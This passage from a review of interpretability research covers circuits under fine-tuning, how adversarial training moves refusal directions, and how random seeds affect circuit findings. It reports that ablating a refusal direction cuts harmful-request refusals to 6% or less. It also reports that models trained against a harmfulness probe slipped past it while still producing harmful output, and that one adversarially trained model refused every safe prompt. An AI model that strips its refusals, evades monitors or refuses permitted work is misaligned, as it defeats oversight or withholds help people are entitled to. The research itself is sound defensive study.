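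Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, much as directions drift during pretraining. A dictionary fitted to the original model picks up only half of the signal after a 60-degree rotation and none after 90 degrees. Barez and colleagues note that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now represents differently. They recommend treating any claim that a feature is exclusive to one model as a hypothesis.

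### How many cases of erasure pass

Fine-tuning certainly changes circuits, but claiming that it erases them requires the evidence in the last column of the decision table. Prakash and colleagues ran the old circuit in the new models and patched between the old and new models, while Jain and colleagues removed a suppressor and compared relearning with a control. Both teams found that the original mechanisms mostly survived. Neither Wang, Hu and colleagues nor Fetterman ran any of these four tests or claimed that a whole mechanism was erased.

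None of the four studies therefore contains a case of erasure that passes the test. The fine-tuning experiments on names, facts, science questions and diffusion models do not add one, because none compared relearning with a fair control. There are therefore no passing cases in these eight studies, which are only part of the literature.

The count is also weak evidence that erasure is rare, because no team ran all four tests on the same circuit. The closest candidate is the counting model trained at the higher learning rate, where the probe could no longer recover some of the old information. For larger language models, the main obstacle is the control, a second pretraining run on data that never teaches the ability. This is affordable for a model that writes simple stories but expensive for one the size of Llama.

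## Adversarial training and the relocation of mechanisms

In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs or internal perturbations chosen to make it fail. Like ordinary fine-tuning, this favours mechanisms that produce the right answers, but it also favours those that are hard to disrupt. Adversarial training might therefore replace a mechanism that works well but breaks easily with one in other heads or layers.

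### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that most increases the loss $L$, within a size limit $\epsilon$. The outer problem is to find weights $\theta$ that keep the average loss low even on the changed inputs, whose correct output is still $y$. Training alternates between the two problems and usually solves the inner problem only approximately. Since words cannot change by small amounts, researchers often add $\delta$ to each token's embedding. In latent adversarial training, they add it to the residual stream at a later layer.

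As an invented example, suppose component A raises the right answer's score by 3, but an attack within the limit can lower that contribution by 4. Component B raises the score by 2, and an attack can lower its contribution by 0.5. A is more useful on unchanged inputs, but in the worst case it contributes −1 and B contributes 1.5, so adversarial training would favour B.

In some networks, the attention heads that matter most on ordinary inputs are different from those most vulnerable to attack. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) examined Llama Guard 2, Meta's classifier for harmful text, on one dataset. The heads that mattered most were in layers 7 to 14 of 32, and the most vulnerable were in layers 0 and 1. Two smaller classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, showed no such separation. The paper measured only finished models, so its results suggest where adversarial training might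 act but not where it would move a function.

### Refusal in a 7B model

The most direct evidence of relocation comes from work on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in several models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reproduced this result. Removing the direction at every layer cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from over 90% to 6% or less, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

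Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, asked what happens to such a direction during training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a base model with 32 layers, for 500 steps in two ways, with one run of each. The ordinary run was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general conversations. The other used Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which adds a pool of attack prompts and keeps updating them against the current model. Its loss was

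$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}$$

The first term is the loss on the same conversations as in the ordinary run. The second makes harmful answers to the attack prompts less likely, and the third makes a fixed refusal more likely.

At five checkpoints, the team searched for the direction that best controlled refusal, which they call a refusal carrier. For each candidate layer and each of the last five token positions, they subtracted the model's average activity on safe prompts from its average activity on harmful ones. They kept a candidate only if removing it barely affected the model's predictions on safe prompts (a KL divergence of at most 0.10). Among the remaining candidates, they chose the one with the highest score:

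$$S = S_{\text{refuse}} + S_{\text{comply}} - \text{KL}$$

$S_{\text{refuse}}$ measures how closely activity on safe prompts resembles activity on harmful ones after the researcher adds the direction. $S_{\text{comply}}$ measures how closely activity on harmful prompts resembles activity on safe ones after the researcher removes it. Both are cosine similarities, so their maximum is 1. The search left out the last fifth of the layers, so a carrier at layer 24 was close to the deepest layer allowed.

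The team also measured how often a fixed set of attack prompts succeeded and how often the model refused safe prompts that merely sound dangerous:

| Checkpoint | R2D2 carrier: layer | R2D2 carrier: score | R2D2: attacks that succeeded | R2D2: safe prompts refused | SFT: attacks that succeeded | SFT: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 24 | 1.91 | 0% | 100% | 64.0% | 28.4% |
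| Step 50 | 23 | 1.94 | 0% | 100% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| Step 100 | 24 | 1.84 | 0% | 100% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| Step 250 | 0 | 1.13 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| Step 500 | 0 | 1.07 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

The reference checkpoint is the first at which a model gave stable refusals, at step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

Until step 100, the R2D2 model blocked every attack in the fixed set, but it also refused every safe prompt. Human judges who read its replies to 60 harmless requests at step 50 found none even partly helpful. By step 500, they rated 25% of the replies fully helpful and another 62% partly helpful. But with new attacks generated for each checkpoint, the highest attack success rate also rose, from 0% at step 50 to 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

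In the ordinary training run, the carrier had already moved to an early layer by step 50, yet the model remained vulnerable throughout, so a carrier in an early layer does not indicate robustness. Both runs used the same conversations. Ordinary training on them may have moved the carrier, with the adversarial terms only delaying the move, but one run of each kind is not enough to tell.

Lan and colleagues' results don't fit two other explanations they considered for robustness, that refusal had spread across more directions or that its directions had rotated further. The effective rank, which would be 1 if all the candidate directions lined up, stayed between 1.23 and 1.27. By step 500, the main directions had rotated by up to 53 degrees in the ordinary run but only 43 degrees in the more robust R2D2 run. The rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team calculated it from raw activity.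 Activity in the residual stream grows with depth, so the late layers probably dominate the calculation and could hide a change in the early ones.

### Whether the refusal mechanism moved

The carrier is the top-ranked of many candidates, so its location could jump from one end of the network to the other if two nearly tied candidates swapped ranks. Near ties occur elsewhere. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied two refusal directions in Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B, and removing one of them had about the same effect at any layer from 9 to 31. The search method matters too. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two methods of finding refusal directions, and both yielded directions that could induce refusal, differing only slightly in strength.

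Lan and colleagues report no runner-up scores, so the margins are unknown. But the winning score fell from 1.84 for layer 24 at step 100 to 1.13 for layer 0, so the earlier winner must have either lost at least 0.71 points or exceeded the KL limit. A small change in the scores of two nearly tied layers therefore can't explain the move.

The team suggests that the KL limit played a part, since late-layer directions can become less usable under it while still separating harmful from safe prompts. A rise in KL from 0.09 to 0.11 would then be enough to disqualify a direction that otherwise worked as well as before. The paper gives no KL values for the disqualified candidates, so the move could reflect either a large change in the model or a small change near the limit. The earlier shifts between layers 24 and 23 are small enough that the two layers may have nearly tied.

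The causal tests raise a more serious doubt about whether layer 0 took over the job of layer 24. If the layer-0 direction carries refusal, removing it should make the model refuse less, but the model refused more. At step 500, removing it raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 36% and cut attack success from 25% to 0.3%. Removing the three main directions at that layer raised refusals of safe prompts to 97%. Lan and colleagues conclude that a small carrier controls refusal while reducing usefulness. The results show only that layer 0 influences refusal.

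$S_{\text{refuse}}$ fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20 when the carrier moved, so adding the new carrier did little to make activity on safe prompts resemble activity on harmful ones. The other parts of the score hardly changed.

Removing a direction sets the activity along it to zero, and the choice of replacement value matters, as it does for heads. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, even harmless prompts have values well away from zero along the refusal direction, so setting it to zero need not stop refusals. Something similar could explain the results for Mistral, though nobody has tested this.

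The test of the late carrier was also confounded. At step 50, removing the three main directions at layer 23 stopped the model from refusing safe prompts, but every reply to the 60 harmless requests was then empty or nonsensical.

A carrier is a direction to which many heads and MLP layers may contribute, not a circuit. The best layer for removing it can change even if no head changes its function, for instance if later layers begin to use the signal differently. To show that a circuit moved, researchers would have to identify the components that write and read the direction at each checkpoint, then patch them.

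Different measures of location can also disagree. When *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* doubled the dose of fine-tuning from 50 to 100, the weight changes moved deeper into all four models, but the layer that marked the transition in a refusal-recovery test stayed the same on average. Lan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that the best place to intervene, under their selection rule, changed during training, but weak evidence that the refusal mechanism itself moved.

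### A model in which the layer stayed the same

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found no such move in Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared the original model with two versions given further adversarial training, one with perturbations to the token embeddings and the other with perturbations at layer 4. They calculated a refusal direction at each layer and removed it. Removing the direction calculated at layer 14 was the most effective in all three models.

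Training with perturbations at layer 4 made the model's representation of refusal more concentrated. The two strongest directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training with perturbed embeddings. This concentration made refusal easier to remove. After the team removed each model's own refusal direction, the layer-4 model refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original and 38% for the model trained with perturbed embeddings.

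Llama 2 7B Chat had safety training before the experiment, whereas Mistral-7B had to learn refusal during it. An established mechanism may be more likely to stay where it is. The two teams also used different attacks and different rules for choosing a layer, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

### Smaller circuits in GPT-2 small

The best adversarial experiment on a circuit already mapped head by head is in Elimadi (2026), *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi first tried to train a model from scratch, but it reached only 55.4% accuracy on the name task after 9.9 billion tokens. He therefore continued training the pretrained GPT-2 small, which already contains the circuit.

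One standard model and six adversarial ones started from this checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The adversarial models minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss after a ten-step search for harmful changes to the token embeddings. The six models combined two values of $\alpha$ (0.2 and 0.5) with three limits on the size of the changes.

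Some models resist a weak attack but fail against a stronger one. To exclude them, Elimadi required the losses under a one-step and a ten-step attack to differ by no more than 0.10. Four adversarially trained models passed. In the most robust of these, the ten-step attack raised the loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 in the standard model.

All seven models kept an accuracy of 99.4 to 99.6% on the name task. Elimadi ranked their edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts and tested circuits of increasing size until they reached a given faithfulness:

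| Faithfulness | Edges needed, standard model | Edges needed, most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The other three qualifying models needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. A separate pair of models trained on another collection of web text gave a similar result. One needed 4,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 for 95%, while the other needed 1,000 and 2,000.

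These ratios depend on small differences in faithfulness. At 1,000 edges, the standard circuit reached 0.87 and the robust one 0.91, so a gap of four percentage points produces a fourfold difference in circuit size. The robust circuit's faithfulness also fell from 0.97 at 2,000 edges to 0.92 at 4,000, before rising to 0.98 at 8,000. If faithfulness had to stay above 0.95 as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000, so the eightfold difference would shrink to twofold.

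All five robust models had smaller high-faithfulness circuits, which is fairly good evidence that adversarial training made them smaller. The size of the effect is much less certain. Elimadi trained only two standard models, one on each text collection, and did not measure how much circuit size varies between standard runs with different seeds or between samples of prompts. A smaller circuit could also mean that the model has fewer backup routes. Elimadi looked for hidden backups, but only in circuits of 10 to 14 components, which were far from faithful.

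Simpler internal features did not always mean a smaller circuit. Elimadi used a sparse autoencoder to count the features active at the relevant positions in the name task, and found 1,196 in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. Yet both models' circuits needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness.

Performance on the greater-than task fell at every strength of adversarial training. The difference in probability between later years and the others was 0.71 before the extra training, 0.67 in the standard model and 0.44 in the most robust one. The robust model also needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness on this task (2,000 against 8,000), but Elimadi does not consider the comparison fair because the models no longer performed equally well.

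The experiment measured the size of the circuits but not their location. Elimadi does not report which heads the two circuits contain or how much they overlap. The robust model's 1,000 edges might all be among the standard model's 4,000, or they might be mostly different. Even if all 1,000 were shared, the overlap would be only 0.25, because the shared edges are divided by the larger circuit's 4,000. A better test of whether the mechanism moved would be the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one.

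### Attention heads and MLP layers under other objectives

The components behind refusal can also differ when training involves no attacks. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) with three objectives. The first was ordinary SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, added written reasoning justifying each safety decision. The third, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

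The team then patched whole layers, and after that the MLP layers and attention heads with the largest estimated effects. In Llama, the most influential component after SFT was head 25 of layer 30, whose negative effect (−0.33) means that it worked against refusal. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the MLP in layer 31 dominated with an effect of +0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP layers.

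Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a shift from attention heads to MLP layers, but only Llama showed the full shift. In Qwen, MLP layers dominated under all three objectives. In Gemma, heads and MLP layers contributed about equally after SFT and ORPO, while MLP layers dominated after reasoning-augmented SFT. Whole-layer effects peaked late in the network in every case, so the objectives changed the kind of component involved more than the depth.

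The comparison is also between separately trained models, so it does not show a mechanism moving from heads to MLP layers in any one of them. Training set size may explain some of the difference, since ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other two objectives used about 20,000. Measurement noise may also contribute. When the team resampled the prompts, the ranking of components was fairly stable in Qwen but not in Gemma after SFT or ORPO, where the rank correlations were 0.45 and 0.39. Two evaluations of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint classified 18 of 256 harmless prompts differently.

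Attention heads and MLP layers may also be successive stages of one mechanism. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces a pathway from attention to MLP layers in several chat models. If refusal normally works this way, a larger effect in the MLP layers could mean that the balance between the stages changed while both stayed in use.

Which components carry refusal can depend on the mix of tasks in pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) pretrained small models on either a balanced or an unbalanced mix, then trained them to refuse one kind of task. After balanced pretraining, refusal depended on the second layer's attention pattern, and the MLP did not contribute. After unbalanced pretraining, the MLP and the information that attention copied also contributed. In both cases, refusal used the components that had been most important in the pretrained circuit.

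*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked easily removable refusal directions in a small OLMo 2 model to refusals in the training data that all begin in much the same way. More varied openings could make refusal harder to remove, even without adversarial training.

### Monitors and edits at one layer

Adversarial training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mechanism to move. Attention heads exchange roles in ordinary pretraining, SFT moved the refusal carrier earlier than R2D2 did, and layer 14 kept its role in Llama 2 under two kinds of adversarial training. These experiments are not good evidence that adversarial training typically relocates mechanisms.

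These results give developers reason to be careful with tools that depend on one layer. A monitor only has to find the relevant information at its layer, whereas an edit has to change the output without damaging much else, so a layer can remain suitable for one and not the other. In the R2D2 run, a monitor at layer 24 might have continued to detect harmful prompts after the carrier moved, while an edit there might have begun to disturb answers to safe ones. Lan and colleagues did not test either tool.

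A monitor can also fail when the information stays in the same layer. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes training models against a fixed linear probe for harmful content. The models' activations shifted to the other side of the probe's boundary, but their outputs remained largely harmful, and a new linear probe on the same layer could still have detected the harmful feature.

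The layer with the largest patching effect is not always the best one to edit. In the Gemma model with reasoning-augmented SFT, Nguyen and colleagues reduced attack success by 18.8 percentage points when they steered at the layers where the refusal direction was largest, but by only 5.8 points at the layers with the strongest causal effects. Steering single heads was unreliable in both models they tested. Llama's output became repetitive, while Gemma after SFT barely changed, which they attribute to self-repair.

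A similar problem affects defences trained at a single point. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found that protecting only the last token at the last layer was ineffective, and protecting several tokens at an earlier layer worked much better.

Developers who rely on a monitor or an edit should therefore refit and retest it at several layers after each round of training. This takes little compute for monitors, because one run of the model produces the activity of every layer.

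## What repeated training runs show about reliability

Lan and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so nobody knows whether the refusal carrier would move to the first layer in a second run. Most claims about circuits share this weakness. A researcher who finds a circuit in one trained model cannot tell which of the circuit's details would appear in every such model and which arose by chance in that run. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the model with a different seed.

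### What a seed changes

A new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training data. In Pythia it also changes the training sequences themselves, because the program shuffles the documents before joining them and cutting the result into sequences of equal length.

The heads in a layer differ only in their random weights at the start of training. If a researcher swapped all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in one layer before training, the finished network would compute the same function with the two heads' jobs exchanged, so a head's number is arbitrary. If two runs of a model with 12 heads per layer each develop one name mover in layer 9, the two name movers have a one in twelve chance of sharing a number. Lists of head numbers from different seeds would overlap very little even if both runs had learned the same algorithm, so researchers have to match heads by what they do.

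Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so layers are not interchangeable, but many steps of a computation could take place in any of several layers. If a task has more than one solution, the random initialization may also determine which one the network learns.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of how much the random seed matters in language models. It adds nine training runs to the original one for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs.

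The timing was very consistent. Models of every size began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also began to improve around then, and most levelled off by step 10,000. This fits the periods in which Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues saw circuits form, and van der Wal and colleagues suggest that core functions emerge at the same stage regardless of the seed. This is only indirect evidence about circuits, because a rise in accuracy does not show which heads caused it.

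Runs of the same size also had similar accuracy, but they often disagreed on individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. On two sets of science questions, $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Similar average scores can therefore hide considerable differences in what the runs have learned.

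Two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both had 410 million parameters and a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in their loss. Someone who trained a single model of this size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier, and the loss spikes would have been the only warning.

The new runs changed the initial weights and the data together, so they do not show which matters more. Cost also limited the runs to models of at most 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues report that another group trained ten models of seven billion parameters from different initial weights but had not released the checkpoints.

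### The same job in different layers

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model work out which sense of an ambiguous word fits its context. Their main analysis used one run each of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, and these heads emerged on a similar schedule in both. They then repeated the analysis on nine more seeds of Pythia-14M, at every checkpoint. According to Biderman and colleagues, the most important heads were in different layers depending on the seed.

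Conclusions about a head's position can also depend on how researchers define the head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared previous-token heads across nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia. The main measure was how much of its attention a head gives to the previous token. An alternative measure divided this by the attention the head gives to the current token. Both measures gave the same results about when the heads develop, but different results about where they are located.

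A circuit's wiring can differ between training runs even more than its position. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studied a retrieval task that requires following a chain, such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?". Three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, learned to follow three-step chains almost perfectly. Muşat worked out each circuit by hand and checked it with ablations.

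Each network used four heads, although three would have been enough. In all three networks, the first head linked the two halves of each pair, much as a previous-token head links neighboring tokens for an induction head to use. The rest of the circuit differed greatly between networks. Some variety is expected, because there are 495 ways to place four heads in 12 layers with one head each, even before considering what each head passes on. Chance is the likely cause of the differences, since Muşat describes a single training recipe for all three networks, but Muşat does not isolate the effect of the seed.

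The order of learning was much more regular than the wiring. Muşat trained 64 more networks, each with one to eight layers, to output every step of the chain, not just the last. In every run, the error on the first step fell below a set level before the error on the second did, and so on along the chain. The task probably imposes this order because each later step builds on earlier ones, but it doesn't determine which layers compute each step.

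### The same accuracy from different rules

A seed can also change the rule a network follows, and ordinary test data may not reveal the difference. Suppose every sentence in a version of the name task has the form "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to". A network could answer with the name that was not repeated or with the first name, and either rule would always be right. The two rules give different answers only when the order of the names changes.

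In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks with this kind of ambiguity. Models with perfect accuracy on familiar data followed different rules on unfamiliar data. The team could predict which rule each model would follow by looking only at its attention patterns on familiar data.

When they ablated the patterns, however, they found that a pattern could work against the rule it predicted. A reliable correlation across hundreds of runs can therefore help forecast behaviour without identifying the mechanism that causes it. A researcher with only one model could not have found the correlation, and might have assumed that the attention pattern explained the model's rule.

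In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) counted how often a particular kind of head forms. They trained small transformers to classify the sum of five numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. In some training examples, the sum and the largest number were both odd or both even, so a shortcut of checking only the largest number gave the right answer. They varied how often the shortcut worked and trained 30 networks with different seeds in each configuration. They counted a run as generalising if, at any logged point, the network correctly answered all 2,048 questions in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong.

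They labelled a head robust if it passed two tests:

- Ablating the head lowered accuracy both on examples where the shortcut works and on examples where it fails.
- Patching the head's activity between the two kinds of example carried performance over in both directions, with an average score above 0.5.

The table shows how many of the 30 runs ever had at least one robust head, and how many generalised:

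| Network | Shortcut works in | Runs with a robust head | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 50% of examples | 10 | 10 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads per layer | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads per layer | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head per layer | 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head per layer | 90% | 27 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads per layer | 50% | 23 | 0 |
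| 2 layers, 2 heads per layer | 90% | 30 | 23 |

Surprisingly, the two-layer networks generalised more often when the shortcut worked in 90% of the examples. Chou and Hoang propose that a network that has learned the shortcut learns almost nothing more from the examples where it works, so the exceptions dominate further training. In the largest networks, the exceptions eventually produced gradients about 17 times as large, on average, as the other examples did. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The imbalance helped in all four of their main tasks, but a second layer didn't always help, and in one task a one-layer network did best.

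In the largest network with the 50% shortcut, 23 runs formed a robust head and none generalised, which is the clearest sign that such a head is not enough. The criterion is easy to meet because only one head has to pass at one checkpoint, and the ablation can have a very small effect. Networks with more heads are also more likely to meet it by chance. When the two-layer networks generalised, 96 to 100% of their heads were labelled robust (without the 0.5 threshold), so the change involved almost the whole network rather than one decisive head.

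Timing varied a great deal in these networks, unlike in the Pythia runs. In the largest network with the 90% shortcut, the first robust head formed at epoch 960 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,331. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs reached perfect accuracy on the hard test set at some point, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance. A researcher who trained one network this way and examined only its last checkpoint would probably have concluded that the set-up does not generalise.

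Even 30 runs leave considerable uncertainty. If 23 of 30 generalise, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90%.

### Fine-tuning against a background of reruns

Repeated runs are also necessary for judging how much fine-tuning changes a circuit. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit of 1,000 edges in a pretrained model and another of the same size after fine-tuning. The two share 710 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.55, which looks like a substantial change. The researcher then fine-tunes the original model again with another seed, and the two fine-tuned circuits share 726 edges, an overlap of 0.57. The fine-tuned circuits therefore differ from each other almost as much as the first one differs from the original. Most of the apparent change could be noise from training or from the search for circuits, so the researcher can infer little from the 0.55 about how this fine-tuning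 data affects the model. If the two fine-tuned circuits had overlapped by 0.90, the same 0.55 would be good evidence of a consistent effect.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a procedure in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B several times each with SFT, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They repeated the SFT experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

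The comparison used sparse autoencoders to find features in an earlier and a later layer of each model. Each model's list contains the 10,000 pairs of features that were most strongly active together on 500 texts, and the distance between two models is 1 minus the overlap of their lists. The distances between runs of the same method show the range of noise. A fine-tuning effect stands out from that noise only if the original model is farther from a run than any two runs are from each other.

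| Method and model | Distance between runs | Distance from the original model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen (29 steps) | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT had a clear effect on both models. But the distance between two SFT runs of Qwen was more than half their distance from the original model, so comparing only one run with the original would have attributed too much of the change to the training data. The results for DPO were borderline, and those for GRPO could not be distinguished from noise, although GRPO had improved the model's performance on its task.

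The number of runs limits what such a test can prove. If fine-tuning did no more than a rerun does, the original model would be like one more run, and any of the $k+1$ models could turn out to be the odd one out. Under this assumption, the original lies farther from every run than any two runs lie from each other with probability

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 5, however large the effect. Reaching the customary 1 in 20 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later did 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside the band. These p-values treat the original model as another random result of training, which is debatable because all the runs start from it.

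The team points out that a result inside the band doesn't rule out a change. Suppose every run replaces the same 100 of 10,000 connections, plus another 100 chosen at random. Each run shares 9,800 connections with the original, and any two runs also share about 9,800 with each other. The distances don't reveal that 100 connections changed in the same way every time, but listing the connections that disappear in every run would.

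Measurement also adds noise. Rebuilding the same list of connections on a different type of graphics processor changed the overlap by about as much as a new seed did. The team had reported that DPO's effect grew with longer training but withdrew this claim after rebuilding all the lists on one type of processor.

The lists record which features are active together, not which ones cause the output, so they are not circuits. In a causal test, the features specific to the fine-tuned model did affect its output, but there was no consistent evidence that SFT had made them more important. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a change in structure but not in mechanism. The circuit-overlap figures from the fine-tuning experiments on science questions and diffusion models came without a range from repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of that turnover was ordinary variation between runs.

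### Different circuits from the same weights

Searches for a circuit can give different results even if nobody retrains the model. This variation is called discovery noise, and it comes from the search itself, including the choice of example prompts and settings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in five Pythia models with a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some other tokens, then "A B C", and has to continue with "D".

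The team drew the tokens from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times in each of the five conditions and obtained 75 circuits in total. Their search method, ACDC, removes a connection if doing so barely affects the output.

The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one frequency band also improved performance in the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands alone achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band gave different circuits that performed the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many equally good sets of connections.

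Their tests could detect real differences between circuits. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, and their procedure also found that the circuits differed in function.

The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

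Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts. They delete a random selection of the example prompts, search for the circuit, and repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions. A component stays in the circuit if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $\tau$. If neither inclusion nor exclusion has enough votes, the method abstains and leaves the component out. With 99.9% confidence, each decision it does make would stay the same after adding, removing or replacing up to

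$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

examples, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each one. With the team's settings for image networks, a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering ten edits with the same threshold would require deleting about 94% of the examples each time, which works only with large sets.

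On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the best ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both reached 100% accuracy. On the greater-than task, it had 75% fewer edges.

Voting can cause problems if a network has interchangeable parts, as the copying results suggest. If either of two connections can do a job and each search picks one at random, each gets half the votes and the method leaves out both, although the computation needs one of them. The certified circuits still got every answer right on these tasks, but accuracy can stay at 100% while the logit difference shrinks. The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not differences between training runs.

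Some variation within one model is real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number and scored every connection in Gemma 2 2B on each type. The types fell into about five groups, with similar scores within each group. Problems with the longer number first and those with the longer number second fell into different groups, and accuracy on the two orders differed by more than 20 percentage points in some cases. The matching differences in structure and accuracy suggest that the model treats the two orders differently, though differences in structure alone would be weak evidence.

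To separate these kinds of variation, researchers have to repeat one step at a time:

| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | Possible sources of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The search, on similar prompts | Weights and task | Discovery noise |
| The search, on another type of problem | Weights | Discovery noise, or a different computation |
| Fine-tuning | Pretrained weights and data | Discovery noise, or chance in fine-tuning |
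| Pretraining | Architecture and text collection | Discovery noise, or chance in pretraining |

The top row is the baseline for the others. If two searches of the same model overlap by only 0.6, an overlap of 0.6 between two models is no evidence that their circuits differ.

### The level at which claims replicate

Claims about roles, such as "some head moves the name", fall between claims about components and claims about an algorithm. Claims about components are the least likely to hold in another run, since even the layer varied between runs in the study of ambiguous words. Biderman and colleagues argue that a statement about one numbered neuron describes an implementation detail, which is the wrong level for a scientific theory.

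Roles are more consistent across training runs than exact wiring. All three of Muşat's networks had a head that linked the two halves of a pair, though the rest of their wiring differed. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of the name task stayed the same within a training run while the heads performing them changed, but this doesn't show whether other runs would use the same steps.

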